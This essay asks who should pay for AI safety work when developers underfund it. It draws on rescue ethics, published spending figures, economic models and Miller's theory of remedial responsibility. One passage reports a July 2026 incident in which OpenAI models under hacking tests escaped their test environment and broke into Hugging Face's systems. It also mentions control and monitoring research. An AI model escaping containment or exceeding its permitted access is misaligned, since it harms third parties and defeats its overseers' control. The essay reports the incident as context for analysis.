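# Who must take up the slack when AI developers fail to fund safety

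## What does it mean to take up the slack for someone else?

Taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share of a common task because others have done less than theirs. Philosophers have argued for some fifty years over whether anyone is obliged to do this, mostly with famine relief, refugees and greenhouse gases in mind. The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers") create risks that other people bear, and many people think developers should pay for the work that reduces those risks. "Safety funding" is the money, staff time and computing power that go into making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, including outside testing and policy work. If developers provide too little of it, governments or donors (people and foundations that give money to safety work without any legal obligation to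 do so) could pay in their place, but it is much less clear whether they ought to.

### Ten adults at a pond

Most of the philosophical argument goes back to *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Peter Singer imagined a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can pull the child out but would muddy their clothes. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must do it. Singer drew from the case the general principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.

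The question is harder when more than one person could help. *Partial Compliance Theory*, a survey of the debate by Kugelberg and Stemplowska, discusses a version with ten drowning children and ten adults, any one of whom could rescue all ten children. Suppose each adult ought to rescue one child, but nine adults leave without rescuing anyone. What must the tenth do?

The adults' *fair share* is one child each, which is what each would have to do if everyone who ought to help did. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, uses the same definition and shows that fair shares need not be equal. He describes two rescuers and three children drowning in a pond. One rescuer can save two children as easily as the other can save one, so their fair shares are two and one.

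Philosophers call it *full compliance* when all ten adults do their part and *partial compliance* when only some do. An adult who could help but walks away *defaults*. If nine adults default and the tenth saves one child, which is her share, the nine children still in the water are the *slack*. She takes up the slack if she goes back in for them.

A shortfall can occur without anyone defaulting. If a fallen tree had kept nine adults from reaching the water, none of them would have done wrong, and the tenth would be the only rescuer there. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that writers sometimes use "noncompliance" for any conduct that falls short, however innocent, and sometimes only for wrongful conduct. Much of the dispute is about whether this difference should matter to the tenth adult, who faces the same nine children either way.

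The case also assumes that one person can do what the others fail to do. If it took ten people to lift a single child and nine of them left, the one who remained could not save the child and so would have no duty to.

The political philosopher David Miller (2013) describes the general problem in *Taking up the slack?*. Many agents could avert a harm by acting together, and a fair division would assign each a share. Some do their share, while others who could do theirs choose not to. Miller finds this pattern in charitable giving against world poverty, national quotas for ocean fishing, and targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

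### Blame, first payer, backup payer, force

People arguing about who should pay for something often conflate four questions: who is to blame for the problem, who ought to pay first, who ought to pay if that party does not, and whom others may *force* to pay. Miller's *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* gives two examples that help to separate them.

Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car for a day and promise to return it in pristine condition, but an accident damages it. Even if neither is at fault, each owes half the repair bill, so a person can be primarily responsible for paying for damage without being to blame for it. If Ben refuses to pay, he is to blame for refusing, but Mary is still short of half the money. Miller thinks that Charles has no obligation to cover Ben's half merely because Ben won't pay. Charles may have a good reason to, since Mary lent the car out of kindness,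 and if she is partially disabled and relies on the car, he might even have a duty of friendship or charity to pay. Miller allows that members of some groups agree, as a condition of joining, to cover each other's debts, but people who happen to be on the same beach have made no such agreement.

In the other example, a bather is in trouble at sea, and the lifeguard says he will deal with it after he finishes his beer and sandwich. A bystander swims out instead. The lifeguard is to blame, and he should have gone first, with the bystander as backup. Miller argues that the bystander, if strong enough, may force the lifeguard into the water, and may afterwards demand compensation from him for the costs of the rescue. The lifeguard has neither right against the bystander. Miller calls the lifeguard's duty a *duty of justice*, which others may enforce. The bystander has a *humanitarian duty*, which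 others generally may not enforce, though ignoring it would be a moral failing.

Miller is unsure about one variation. Suppose a non-swimmer on the beach cannot get the lifeguard moving in time but could force the bystander to go. In general the answer should be no, but he suspects there may be exceptions where the cost is minimal and the benefit very great. (He has in mind reasonable pressure on the spot, such as threatening to throw a reluctant swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. He leaves open whether the law should compel rescues.)

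There may also be several possible backups, and then someone has to say which of them goes next. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams considers the reverse of the AI case, in which a state defaults, and asks at what point a company should step in. He thinks it is too simple to pick out the responsible party only by its capacity to fix the problem, as other writers usually do.

So a foundation cannot work out what to do with its money just by establishing that AI developers are to blame. Even if the foundation has a duty to step in, that does not excuse the developers. Finley says explicitly that in rescues, people who leave their part to others remain responsible for it, even when someone else does it.

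### Why AI safety has this shape

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a market failure in which many harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers may have too little reason to spend money on reducing them. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Safety knowledge is also close to what economists call a *public good*, because one party's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to keep others from benefiting. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets may therefore supply too little safety.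 Each company pays for its own precautions but cannot capture all the benefit, and each company or country is tempted to rely on what others spend. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety research, which requires large upfront spending and benefits people who did not pay for it, the standard argument for public research grants.

The public-good argument covers only some of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) agrees that research on managing AI's risks is often in the interest of companies and countries that otherwise compete, and worth sharing between them. But it also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt those methods. Donors can pay for new research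 much more easily than for a company's willingness to use methods that already exist. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as everybody's responsibility could weaken the accountability of the leading developers and the states with the most leverage over them.

AI also differs from the pond in that developers create the risks in question, whereas none of the ten adults put the children in the water. A closer analogy would be a pond whose owner rents out leaky boats and leaves the rescuing to passers-by. The owner endangered the children, and so seems to have a weightier and different kind of duty to them than a passer-by has. The passers-by are still in much the same position as the tenth adult. This comparison extends the arguments of Singer, Miller and Finley, who wrote about rescue, poverty and climate and took no position on who should pay for AI safety.

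### An example with invented figures

Suppose the world needs $10 billion of AI safety work a year, and the fair shares are $8 billion for developers, $1.5 billion for governments and $0.5 billion for donors. If developers pay only $2 billion while governments and donors pay their full shares, the total comes to $4 billion, and $6 billion of the work goes undone. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of what AI safety costs or who pays for it now.

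Finley notices that "expect" has two meanings, and both apply here. People can expect $8 billion from developers in the sense that developers owe it, and $2 billion in the sense that developers will actually pay it. The slack is the $6 billion difference.

The example simplifies in two important ways. It takes the fair shares as known, as they would be under a fishing quota, but no comparable agreement divides up the cost of AI safety. It also assumes that a donor's dollar can replace a developer's, which isn't always true. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the leading companies have more capable systems internally than the ones they release, and information about their models that outsiders lack. Some safety work may therefore need the developers' participation, as with the child whom only ten people together could lift.

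Given those cautions, donors can respond in three ways when developers fail to fund safety. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars a year, except for the response that sets no amount in advance.

| Situation | Developers | Governments | Donors | Work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays a fair share | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developers default, donors stop at their share | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
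| Governments and donors divide the remainder afresh | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governments refuse to pay more, donors cover the rest | 2 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

On the *fair-share view*, donors could stop at $0.5 billion. The developers would still owe the missing $6 billion, and their failure to pay would not make the donors responsible for it. The philosopher Liam Murphy defends a version of this view for duties to help others in general, and Miller defends one for duties of justice. Donors may still choose to give more, and on Miller's version they may even have a humanitarian duty to. But neither version automatically increases the donors' share when someone else pays less.

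Or donors could divide the remainder again. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe this as a natural reply to Murphy. It accepts that individual duties come from dividing a collective duty fairly, but it repeats the division each time someone drops out. If five of the ten adults leave the pond, the five who remain owe two children each. In the AI example, the developers pay only $2 billion, which leaves $8 billion. Governments and donors were going to pay in a ratio of three to one, so if they keep that ratio, governments now owe $6 billion and donors owe $2 billion, four times the donors' original share. If governments refuse to pay more than $1.5 billion, the rule applies again and donors alone owe the remaining $6.5 billion, thirteen times their original share. Presumably there is a ceiling, because on most accounts a duty to rescue lapses once the cost becomes unreasonable. Miller says that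 the cost must be significantly less than the harm to the victim, and that it is difficult to be more precise.

Finally, donors could drop the idea of shares and give wherever the next dollar does the most good, given what everyone else will actually pay. Act-consequentialists, who hold that people must do whatever has the best consequences, treat the pond this way. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that, on this view, the nine adults' leaving is a fact about the situation like any other, as the fallen tree would be.

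This is probably the most demanding of the three answers at the pond, where the tenth adult has no better use of their time than saving children, but it may not be for a foundation, which has other uses for its money. If the most useful safety projects already have funding, or if a dollar does more good against malaria, donors might rightly give less than $0.5 billion to AI safety. If the unfunded work includes projects far better than anything else they could support, they might give most of the $6.5 billion. The right sum would also change if developers responded to the donors' money by cutting their own $2 billion.

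## Who pays for AI safety now, and do developers fall short?

In the invented example, developers owed $8 billion and paid $2 billion. Real developers publish only partial figures for what they pay, and no agreement sets what they owe. Accusing them of defaulting requires at least a rough estimate of both amounts.

### What developers spend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the few hard figures on how much developers devote to safety. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. Counting only the research that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%.

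Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers (programs that watch for dangerous uses of a model). It also notes that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour costs a month's salary and uses hardly any compute, so safety research might take up 6% of compute but a much larger share of staff time.

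It also covers a single week, and Anthropic did the measuring. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic reports compute partly because compute is easier to verify than most other inputs to AI research.

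OpenAI's published figure covers only the added cost of monitoring its riskiest work. The company introduced this monitoring after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, and the company says it won't bill customers for it. The total cost depends on how much of OpenAI's work is monitored. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Such delays can cost a company a lot of money without appearing in figures for safety spending.

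Developers also fund outside researchers, though the early sums were small. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropic partners, started a fund for independent safety research with a little over $10 million. That December, OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants.

Where companies publish no breakdown, outsiders have tried to infer one from their publications. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used an AI model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that the count missed a separate Anthropic blog devoted to alignment research, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science,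 which lowers its safety share. A more basic problem is that developers don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, while many still publish safety work, particularly if it is commercially useful, so safety's share of what they publish probably overstates its share of what they do.

Even outside evaluators with access to a developer can't tell the public everything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was not auditing safety budgets, but a budget audit would probably meet the same objection, since a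 full account of how a company uses its compute would interest its rivals.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose fuller disclosure. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. In their illustration, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on making AI more capable, and one that has agreed to slow down spends 20%. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and they suggest extra checks. Someone would also have to decide which research counts as capabilities research, and Anthropic's 6% already depends on such a decision.

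### What donors and governments spend

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropy spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on climate in 2023, about twenty times what it gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, published the piece to recruit other donors. A large part of the AI funding came through Coefficient Giving and its main funding partner, the foundation Good Ventures.

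The sums have probably grown since. In March, Hazell (2026) wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, that they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the total would soon pass $1 billion. Informal estimates in the field already have safety nonprofits using about $1 billion a year. They also suggest that donors could eventually make $40 billion to almost $100 billion available, most of it from holders of Anthropic shares, who can't yet sell them freely. Donors could spend that money only once, but even $40 billion would last for decades at the present rate.

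So donors may soon have more money than they can use well. By the same informal estimates, the good projects that still lack funding are several times less effective per dollar than the average funded project, and doubling the spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar again. Coefficient Giving was more optimistic in 2025. It said it could usually point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects Good Ventures was funding, partly because some groups don't suit Good Ventures and partly because many want only a minority of their money from any one source. Both claims can be true, because a project can be a poor use of money by the standards of a few years ago and still be better than what the largest funder would pay for next.

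Coefficient Giving recently granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade it. Redwood was one of the two outside organisations that OpenAI called in after the Hugging Face break-in, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan also reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. That projection covers giving to every cause, and nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety.

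The companies' own pledges are just as open-ended. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so 5% would be worth roughly $50 billion on paper. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares in all will go to the "public good," according to *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has committed $1 billion to expanding its grantmaking. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to people.

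None of this should count as safety funding yet. Anthropic said its fund might, for example, help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, but did not name safety as a purpose. It has ruled out lobbying and political giving, so the fund could not pay for some of the policy work that counts as safety funding here. The fund will be a limited-liability company, which has more freedom than a foundation over when and how it spends. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement showed an intention to act later rather than action now.

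Governments pay for safety work too, mainly through national institutes that test advanced models. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. These start-up sums are a poor guide to present budgets, but they show how unevenly governments began. Donors already supply some of what governments use, whereas in the invented example each had its own share. Coefficient Giving helped to pay for Cybench and LAB-Bench, sets of tests that evaluators use to check models for dangerous hacking and biology skills before release, and national institutes have adopted tests that it funded. The British institute now does work of the kind that Redwood pioneered with donors' money.

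### Falling short of what?

The best-known proposal for a standard dates from October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety. Three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen leading academics called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman co-wrote the proposal, which remains a recommendation. Anthropic's 6% or 12% is far below a third, but the figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured compute rather than money and left out work that serves both safety and capability, while the proposal also counted spending on ethical use.

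In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would spend 20% of the compute it had secured so far on a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and people familiar with it told *Fortune* that it never received the promised share. OpenAI has until the middle of 2027 to keep the promise, and it could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counts. Its total compute has grown so much since 2023 that meeting the literal terms of the promise would now take a fairly small share of it.

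In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) proposes that developers commit a quarter of their compute to safety before models reach a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The proposed share is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost, and ptd calls it "obviously, not enough". Like the one-third proposal, it does not start from an estimate of how much safety work AI needs.

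In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much a society should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, assuming that companies go on developing it. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

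In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption today and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would do as consumption. That gives a simple formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the size of the risk. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. Jones first uses deliberately modest numbers, a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01. Even then, a society should spend 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or nearly 2%, of its income on reducing the risk.

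His full model allows for the fact that spending gets less effective as it grows. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can never remove more than half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
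|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, for example, making spending five times less effective reduces the best level to zero.

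The average depends on ranges that Jones chose, and nobody has good evidence on how effective safety spending is. But he assumed a risk between 0% and 2% in these runs, while the median answer in a survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, a few hundred times what safety nonprofits are thought to spend. No field could quickly put such an increase to good use, so the estimate is more useful as evidence that current spending is too low than as a target for next year. It also covers society as a whole and does not specify who should pay. Jones says that the companies' actions have huge effects on others, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

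### Why a sensible company spends too little

There is reason to expect developers to underpay for safety, even if nobody knows the right amount, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. The policy writer Dean Ball imagined a malicious user causing $5 trillion of damage with a model from Anthropic, which he took to be worth $800 billion. Anthropic would lose at most $800 billion, or 16% of the damage, and other people would bear the remaining 84%.

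Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, puts the most a company could really lose in such a disaster at $400 billion, because much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish. He calculates that if the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected damage is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million. A company that looks only at its own balance sheet will ignore the other $460 million.

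A company that bears 8% of the expected damage may still spend more than 8% of what it should, because the first precautions usually do the most good. Baker allows for this with a model in which each extra dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. In that model, the company would choose to spend $13.3 million, which is 38% of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. That choice leaves more than $100 million in expected damage, most of which the missing $21.9 million would have removed.

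Baker invented the rate at which spending reduces risk, so the 38% is only an illustration. The general argument is more solid, although it applies only to disasters too large for the company to pay for. It also leaves out motives other than money. The people who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and some founded their companies because they were worried about one. Baker himself praises the safety work developers have done.

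The argument is a weak excuse because a company with an incentive to underpay can still choose to pay, unlike in the case of the fallen tree at the pond. Competition is a better excuse, because a company that falls behind less cautious rivals also has less influence over how safe AI becomes.

### What developers can say for themselves

Developers can reply that a lot of safety work is also product work, and that it is unfair to leave it out when counting their contributions. Training models on people's judgments of their answers, for instance, began largely as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. If the purpose of a fair share is to get the necessary work done, such work counts in full, just as a child pulled out of the pond by a paid lifeguard is no less safe. But companies will do this work anyway, so the slack is likely to be in safety work that brings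 them no revenue.

Developers can also say that they can't afford more. Anthropic's accounts, made public in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares on the stock market, show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting effect of revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable, according to the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 (2026), in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*. Anthropic's operating loss for those six months was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It held $131.65 billion in cash.

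But Anthropic has also committed large sums to future computing power. 虎嗅网 puts the total at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at about $800 billion. The cash is therefore not idle, but it is committed to the activity that creates the risk, which is hardly an excuse for having no money left for safety. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, presumably to reassure investors. If he is right, the company may do more than it advertises.

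More safety work need not mean falling behind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The developer can take extra safety compute from serving customers without delaying its next models. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, doing this early lowers it to 14% in the paper's baseline. Of the rules Gan tested, those that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. The model takes the 25% as given, and the outcome depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research yields results, but it still weakens the claim that a developer must choose between safety and keeping up.

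The developers' strongest claim may be that they already do most AI safety research. A rough calculation gives this some support. Anthropic spent about $7.8 billion, or 48% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If half of that went to research and development (an assumption, since these figures don't give the split), and 6% of that half went to safety, the company spent around $230 million on safety compute in six months. That is about $470 million a year before salaries, which is comparable to all philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2024. With the other developers included, the industry could well be spending more on safety than donors and nonprofits combined.

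But developers can pay for most of the safety work that gets done and still pay less than their share. In the invented example, they paid half of the $4 billion total and were $6 billion short.

### How firmly can anyone say that developers default?

Jones's estimates make it likely that society spends too little on AI safety in total. If so, somebody is paying less than their fair share, but the estimates don't show who. It could as easily be governments, which have barely begun to fund safety, as developers.

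The case against developers rests on other evidence. They create the risk, their incentives push them to spend less than they should, and the one company that promised a specific amount appears not to have delivered it. A shortfall is therefore probable, but this evidence is not enough to measure it. Whether Anthropic falls short, and by how much, depends almost entirely on the standard used. Setting aside the mismatch between money and compute, Anthropic's 6% to 12% is between a fifth and a third of the share called for in the 2023 proposal. If the fair share were 10%, Anthropic might already be meeting it.

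A developer can fail in its duty to fund safety even if it is unclear how much that duty requires. Suppose the ten adults at the pond disagree about whether each of them must save one child or two. An adult who saves none fails on either view, while an adult who saves one fails only if the duty is to save two. A developer that spends next to nothing on safety is like the first adult, and Anthropic, on the published figures, is like the second. A donor can therefore be fairly confident that there is slack, and that developers are responsible for some of it, without knowing how much any particular company owes.

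## Who is responsible for paying, and who comes next?

If AI developers pay too little for safety, governments, investors, chip makers and people who have grown rich on AI shares are all candidates to pay the rest. Some of them have much closer links to the problem than a foundation whose money came from retail. David Miller has a theory for choosing between such candidates. He developed it to work out which nations should relieve suffering in other countries, so applying it to AI companies and their investors goes well beyond what he wrote.

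### Six ties to a bad situation

Miller calls a person *remedially responsible* for a bad situation if they have a special obligation to put it right. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, explains the idea with three children who are home alone. Joe, the youngest, scatters his toy soldiers across the living room. He made the mess, so he is the obvious person to clear it up. But the parents might give the job to his eldest sister because they left her in charge, or to the middle child because it was her day for tidying. Although it is a fact that Joe made the mess, the parents still have to decide who should clear it up, and they can decide well or badly.

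Miller starts with the situation that needs fixing. If it would be wrong to leave people in that situation, and someone could remedy it, then somebody must be responsible for doing so. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, warns that if people say only that humanity as a whole must act, each of them can pass the responsibility to someone else. So he looks for ties that connect particular parties to the people in trouble. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, calls this remedial reasoning and contrasts it with reparatory reasoning, which makes those who caused the damage or gained from it pay in proportion. On Miller's approach, the duty may fall on someone who had nothing to do with the damage.

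*Distributing States' Duties* (Collins 2016) defines six kinds of tie. People are *morally responsible* for a situation if they are to blame for it, like a driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist. They are *outcome responsible* if it results from their own choices, whether or not they did anything wrong. If a householder takes every care in felling a tree and it still lands on the neighbour's fence, the householder owes the neighbour a fence but isn't to blame. People are *causally responsible* if they were merely part of the chain of events, like a guest who faints and knocks over a lamp.

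The other three ties don't depend on having caused anything. Someone can *benefit* from a wrong that others did. Williams imagines a robber who shares the stolen money with friends, one of whom had no part in the robbery but still has good reason to give the money back. *Capacity* is the ability to put things right, which seems to make the strongest swimmer on the beach the person who should attempt a rescue. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019) explains Miller's observation that capacity combines how effective someone's help would be with how much they would have to sacrifice. The strongest swimmer might be recovering from an operation, for example. *Community* is shared membership in a group, such as a family or a nation. Everyone has some reason to help look for a missing child, but the child's parents have an additional reason.

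Outcome responsibility doesn't always create a debt. A shop that wins customers by selling better goods is outcome responsible for its neighbour's losses but owes nothing for them. Miller's account of it also varies a little. His 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* limits it to consequences a reasonable person would have foreseen, but in the climate lecture he thinks a polluter who had no reason to suspect that his waste would harm a river must usually still clean it up or pay compensation. The difference hardly matters for AI developers, since several of them were founded by people already worried about the dangers.

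Miller relies on judgement to combine the ties. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes him as saying that "there is no algorithm" for this, and that people have to use their intuitions about how much each tie matters.

### Seven parties, six ties

Brooks also thinks Miller was wrong to consider only nations, because other organisations cause problems and help solve them. He had churches and professions in mind, but the same is true of companies and foundations. The table rates how strongly each party is tied to the risks from AI. The ratings are rough judgements, and others might fill in some cells differently.

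| Party | Moral | Outcome | Causal | Benefit | Capacity | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | little |
| Governments | some | some | some | some | strong | strong |
| Chip makers | some | some | strong | strong | some | little |
| Investors | some | some | some | strong | some | little |
| Donors with AI fortunes | some | some | some | strong | some | little |
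| Users | little | little | little | some | little | little |
| Ordinary donors | little | little | little | little | some | little |

Developers build the systems, know about the dangers and earn the revenue. They also control access to their unreleased models, which some safety work requires. Chip makers contribute heavily to the risk, because nobody could train these models without their products, but they don't decide how anyone trains a model or how carefully. Investors pay for the training and may sit on the board, though a pension fund with a tiny stake has much weaker ties than a large early backer. A single user adds almost nothing to the risk and has very little power to reduce it.

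Governments have some responsibility for the outcome because they allow it. Miller discusses the view that a state that lets a factory emit sulphur dioxide becomes responsible for the pollution, even if it played no direct part. He sees problems with this view when the pollution is old, since regimes and borders change. Those problems barely arise when current governments allow current companies to train a model.

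Some of the ranking holds however much weight each tie is given. Developers score at least as high as investors, chip makers, users and both kinds of donor in every column, so they come before all of these. Governments score higher than developers only on community, so someone who thinks that a state's duty to protect its own people outweighs everything else could put governments first. Governments score higher than ordinary donors in every column, and donors with AI fortunes never score lower than ordinary donors.

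The order in the middle of the table depends on how the criteria are weighted. Chip makers, investors and donors with AI fortunes have gained more from AI than governments have, while governments have more power to fix the problem and closer ties to the people at risk. Most people would probably put governments ahead of the other three, but the theory doesn't require this. The order also doesn't show how much each party should pay.

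### Donors who got rich on AI

Much of the money that may soon reach AI safety belongs to people who own shares in AI companies. A founder helped create the risk, and an engineer who accepted shares as pay helped build the models, but someone who buys shares on the stock market next year will have done neither and may have gained very little.

If Henry Shue's rule for climate change applies to AI, people with the benefit tie would owe at least what they gained. Iwaki reports that Shue, a philosopher, would make rich countries bear the costs of climate change "at least to the extent of the unfair advantage previously taken". In the invented example, developers underpay by $6 billion a year. If that saving ends up in the value of their shares, a person who owns 1% of every developer gains about $60 million a year. Under Shue's rule, this person would owe at least that much, however large the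 rest of their fortune. They would owe more if exposing the public to the danger at all was wrong, because then a larger part of their fortune would come from the wrong.

But benefit may be a poor reason for making people pay. In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. Collins (2017), in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, imagines that the rival airline Qantas was far richer than Air New Zealand and gained many of its passengers after the crash. She thinks Qantas would still not have owed the victims' families anything. If she is right, neither benefit nor capacity is enough to create a duty to repair harm someone else did. Ordinary donors are wealthy outsiders like Qantas, but donors with AI fortunes are more like Air New Zealand's shareholders, who own part of the company that did the harm.

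It is also unclear who is paying when a founder gives $100 million to a safety nonprofit. The gift does as much good as the same amount from anyone else. But if the founder's wealth includes money that the company should have spent on safety, part of the gift is closer to repayment than to charity, which isn't true of an ordinary donor's gift. The company still owes its own share the following year, and the founder's gift doesn't give outside researchers access to the company's models.

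### Where the theory strains

Thom Brooks objects to the way Miller weighs the ties, arguing that if a nation can't help, there is no sense in asking how strongly its other ties oblige it to. *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks 2011) proposes a two-stage procedure instead. In Dzah's version for states, the first stage picks out those that could help without falling below some basic level of sufficiency, and the second uses the other ties to decide between them.

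For AI, it makes more sense to apply the first stage to tasks than to parties. A foundation can pay a university researcher's salary, but it can't examine a model that a company keeps to itself. On Williams's view, lacking the main capacity is not a complete excuse. He imagines a woman in a wheelchair who has set a building on fire. She can't carry anyone out, but she can phone the fire station and help to organise the rescue. Likewise, a developer that says it has too few safety researchers can give outside researchers access to its models.

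In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks also objects that Miller's theory may let states escape the duty to relieve suffering that they caused and are to blame for. This is a real danger with AI. If people always turn to whoever will help soonest, they will keep turning to willing foundations, and developers will learn that they can get away with not paying. But part of Brooks's complaint was that no international mechanism holds guilty states to account, whereas governments can tax AI companies, regulate them and make them liable for harm.

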